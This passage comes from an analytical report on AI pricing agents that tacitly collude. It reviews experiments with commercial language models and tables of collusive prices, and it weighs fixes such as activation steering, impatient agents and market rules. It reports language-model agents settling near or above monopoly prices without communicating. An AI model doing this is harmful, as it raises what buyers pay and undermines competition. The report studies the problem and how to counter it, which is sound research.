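| One agent cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 23% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 1.78 | 21% | 67% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 100% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 42% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | 26% |

Keppo and colleagues measured every price increase against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five, so their percentages understate collusion in the larger markets. The last column uses the right benchmarks for each number of sellers, and it shows that three agents reached the full monopoly price and four got almost halfway there from the competitive price. Even the corrected figure for five sellers is too low, because those runs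 never settled and the researchers recorded the lowest of the five prices in the last period.

Making one agent impatient removed a little over half of the excess price, although in theory one impatient seller is enough to remove all of it. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent settled at a price of about 1.65 and the impatient one at 1.60. The impatient agent's most profitable reply to 1.65 would have been 1.55, so it was not fully exploiting its rival.

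The result was much worse with GPT-5-mini, where a mixed pair charged 2.00, still above the monopoly price. Each setting had only five runs, but prices varied little between them. Fixing only one of two agents can therefore leave buyers paying more than a cartel would charge, even when fixing both would bring the price almost down to cost.

An agent that couldn't see its rival's prices had a larger effect on the price than an impatient one. In the run described in detail, it chose 1.60 early on and stayed there. Its rival tried charging more, got no response, and settled at 1.55. Garra's randomly pricing entrant, which also ignored its rivals, may have worked for the same reason. Giving the agents models of different sizes had almost no effect on the price, although they took more than twice as long to settle. The smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

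In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues steered the activations of only some of the sellers. They report how closely the steering strength correlated with the average price and profit gain:

| Agents steered | Correlation with price | Correlation with profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.54 (not significant) | 0.49 (not significant) |
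| 2 of 3 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Steering one agent of two gave nearly as strong a correlation between steering strength and price (0.87) as steering both, but a small, steady effect would give the same correlation as a large one. The average prices also appear to include the steered agent's own price, so they could move even if the other seller ignored it. Each correlation rests on only seven steering strengths, so the result for one agent of three could reflect a weak effect or too little data. When the researchers multiplied all prices by about ten, the correlation for one agent of two fell to 0.28 and was no longer significant.

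### Markets that mix commercial models

Real sellers will use models from different companies, some more prone to collusion than others. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested such mixes with four inexpensive models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Four sellers competed in the logit market for 200 periods, without communicating. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times and measured the last 50 periods. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

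| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs with stable prices (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Across all combinations, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Only the market with one of each model was clearly less collusive, and that result is significant on just one of Lee's two tests after correction for the number of comparisons. The differences between individual pairs are therefore merely suggestive.

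DeepSeek was the most competitive of the models that settled on a price, so the mixed markets give some idea of what happens when half the sellers adopt a less collusive agent. Replacing two of four Claude sellers with DeepSeek lowered the average price from 1.91 to 1.56, close to the 1.51 in the all-DeepSeek market. Replacing two of four Gemini sellers lowered it only from 2.29 to 1.82. The DeepSeek sellers in that market charged 1.79, so an agent that prices competitively against copies of itself may charge more when its rivals do.

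Lee traces the difference to the first thirty periods. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, and prices then fell. After about thirty periods, both models almost stopped changing their prices. When a rival newly undercut them, they lowered their own price in the next period only about one time in five. Prices usually settled higher in markets with Gemini, where they had started higher. A fix applied after prices have settled may therefore work differently from one applied at the start, which is another reason to test fixes on collusion that has already formed.

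GPT-5 nano's prices, by contrast, kept drifting, sometimes far above the monopoly level. Only 11 of the 100 runs that included it settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it, so one unsuitable model can make a whole market unstable. Prices in an unstable market are not necessarily low. For example, two Gemini and two GPT sellers charged 2.06 on average.

In the mixed markets, the sellers that kept prices high profited less than their competitors. Gemini sellers had a profit gain of 0.59, while the DeepSeek sellers competing with them had 0.87, because DeepSeek charged six cents less and Gemini seldom responded. A regulator that fixed only the most profitable agents would leave Gemini unchanged. Collina and colleagues also recommend looking at the less profitable sellers, though for a different reason.

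Field evidence suggests that one seller can hold back collusion in a very small market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. To separate the software's effect from local conditions, they used adoption decisions at the headquarters level. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted. Stations without the software did not necessarily use a simple manual method to set prices, and the study can't show whether one such station would be enough to hold back collusion among five or ten.

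Collina and colleagues cite laboratory studies with similar results. Two found that prices rose as more sellers used algorithms, and another found that markets with both people and algorithms could have lower prices than markets with only people.

Counting firms can also overstate how many independent sellers a market has. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, tested 20 language models from 19 developers in an auction. After they removed the effect of information all bidders could see, bids from two deployments of the same model had a correlation of 0.053, compared with 0.0001 for different models. The correlation is small, but it means copies of a model still make partly the same choices when they have different owners and instructions. This is also a reason for the developer to apply a fix, since that would reach all the copies at once.

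### Would the owner keep the fix?

Suppose two sellers in the logit market are both charging the monopoly price of 1.925, and one installs a fix that makes its agent always charge 1.473. While its rival stays at 1.925, the fixed seller earns about 36.8 per period, more than the 33.75 it earned by colluding. Once the rival responds by cutting its price to 1.473, each earns 22.29.

The owner gains about 3 per period until the rival responds and loses about 11.5 per period afterwards. With patience of 0.95, the fix raises the owner's total discounted profit only if the rival takes at least 31 periods to respond. For a firm that weights next year's profit at 0.95, that delay would have to be about 30 years, however often prices change. Even an owner that expects a slow response would do better with an agent that undercuts selectively, since the best undercut earns 41.17.

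If the rival has already installed a permanent fix, the owner gains nothing by removing its own, because a price of 1.473 is the best reply to a price of 1.473. Removing the fix never lowers the owner's profit in this example, and it adds 11.46 per period if the rival also removes its fix and both return to colluding. A no-regret algorithm reduces its owner's profit less than a permanent fix does, because a rival that leads with a higher price can raise the owner's profit to 29.5. That is still less than the collusive profit, and buyers benefit less than they do from a permanent fix.

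The incentives change with more sellers. The next table applies the same reasoning to four sellers. The fixed ones always charge the competitive price of 1.33, and the others choose the common price that maximises their joint profit.

| Fixed sellers | Price of the others | Average price buyers pay | Profit of a fixed seller | Profit of each other seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.05 | 2.05 | – | 20.1 |
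| 1 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 14.2 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.37 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 4 | – | 1.33 | 8.1 | – |

Fixing one seller removes more than four-fifths of the excess price, and fixing two removes about 95 percent. A single bidder who stays outside a bidding ring has a similar effect. The calculation assumes that the other sellers respond sensibly, which the experiments suggest they may not. Even if they all kept their prices at 2.05, the fixed seller would take about four-fifths of the potential customers, and the average price that buyers pay would be about 1.43.

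If only one seller is fixed, its owner gains 5.9 per period by removing the fix, as profit rises from 14.2 to 20.1. If one other seller is also fixed, the gain is only about 0.3, from 9.5 to 9.9. With two or three others fixed, it is 0.3 or zero. An owner therefore has the most to gain from removing a fix when no other seller has one. Two owners could still earn much more by removing their fixes together, so each owner's decision depends on whether it expects the other to keep its fix.

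Riemer and colleagues warn that firms that do without powerful agents may be at a competitive disadvantage. In this example, the fixed seller earns more than its colluding rivals, 14.2 against 9.9, because it undercuts them. It is worse off only compared with a market where no seller has been fixed. An owner that compares its profit with its competitors' might keep the fix, while one that compares it with last year's would probably remove it.

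Lee's results suggest that owners could switch to more competitive agents on their own. A firm with a Gemini agent that saw its DeepSeek rivals earning more might switch to DeepSeek. If all four firms did so, their profit gain would fall from 0.72 to 0.24. This is speculation, because Lee did not let firms choose their models or test markets with three sellers of one kind and one of another. Owners would also have this incentive only when an agent is both less collusive and more profitable than its rivals in the same market, and GPT-5 nano earned less than every model it faced.

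If a developer applies the fix, its customers can't switch it off, but they can change developers or run a model with public weights themselves. Riemer and colleagues argue that competition among AI vendors doesn't protect buyers, because the vendors would compete to supply agents that find collusive prices faster. Developers whose models currently keep prices highest would have the most to lose from applying the fix.

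### A rule that binds everyone

A market rule applies to every agent, so nobody needs to know how many have been fixed. When the FCC hid bidders' identities, it hid them from both habitual signallers and honest bidders. A firm that replaces its agent still faces the same reserve price, display rule or fine, and so does a new competitor whose software no regulator has seen. A rule can also remove the owner's reason to prefer an agent that colludes, as the dynamic display rule does in theory when its margin is large enough.

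Changing the market rules requires someone with both the power and the will to do it. An auctioneer can set the terms of its own sale. A platform can set rules for the sellers on its site, but it may tolerate high prices because it earns a commission. For two competing petrol stations, only a government can change the rules for both, and it may have no legal power to act against high prices that nobody agreed on. An agent's owner, by contrast, can install a fix today without anyone's permission.

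A mistake in a market rule also affects everyone in the market. A minimum price set too high raises what all buyers pay, and a cap on displayed prices set below sellers' costs can leave the page with no offers. But if a steering vector makes one firm's agent charge too much, that firm's customers can buy elsewhere.

A government could combine the two approaches by requiring some or all sellers to install a fix. It would then have to check that they kept it, which is harder than publishing a rule for a sale. In the four-seller example, two reliable fixes bring buyers most of the benefit and leave the other owners little to gain from colluding, so the government might not have to check everyone. A court order against a few firms could have this effect in a small market, but it would have to last, because the remaining agents could raise their prices again as soon as it expired.
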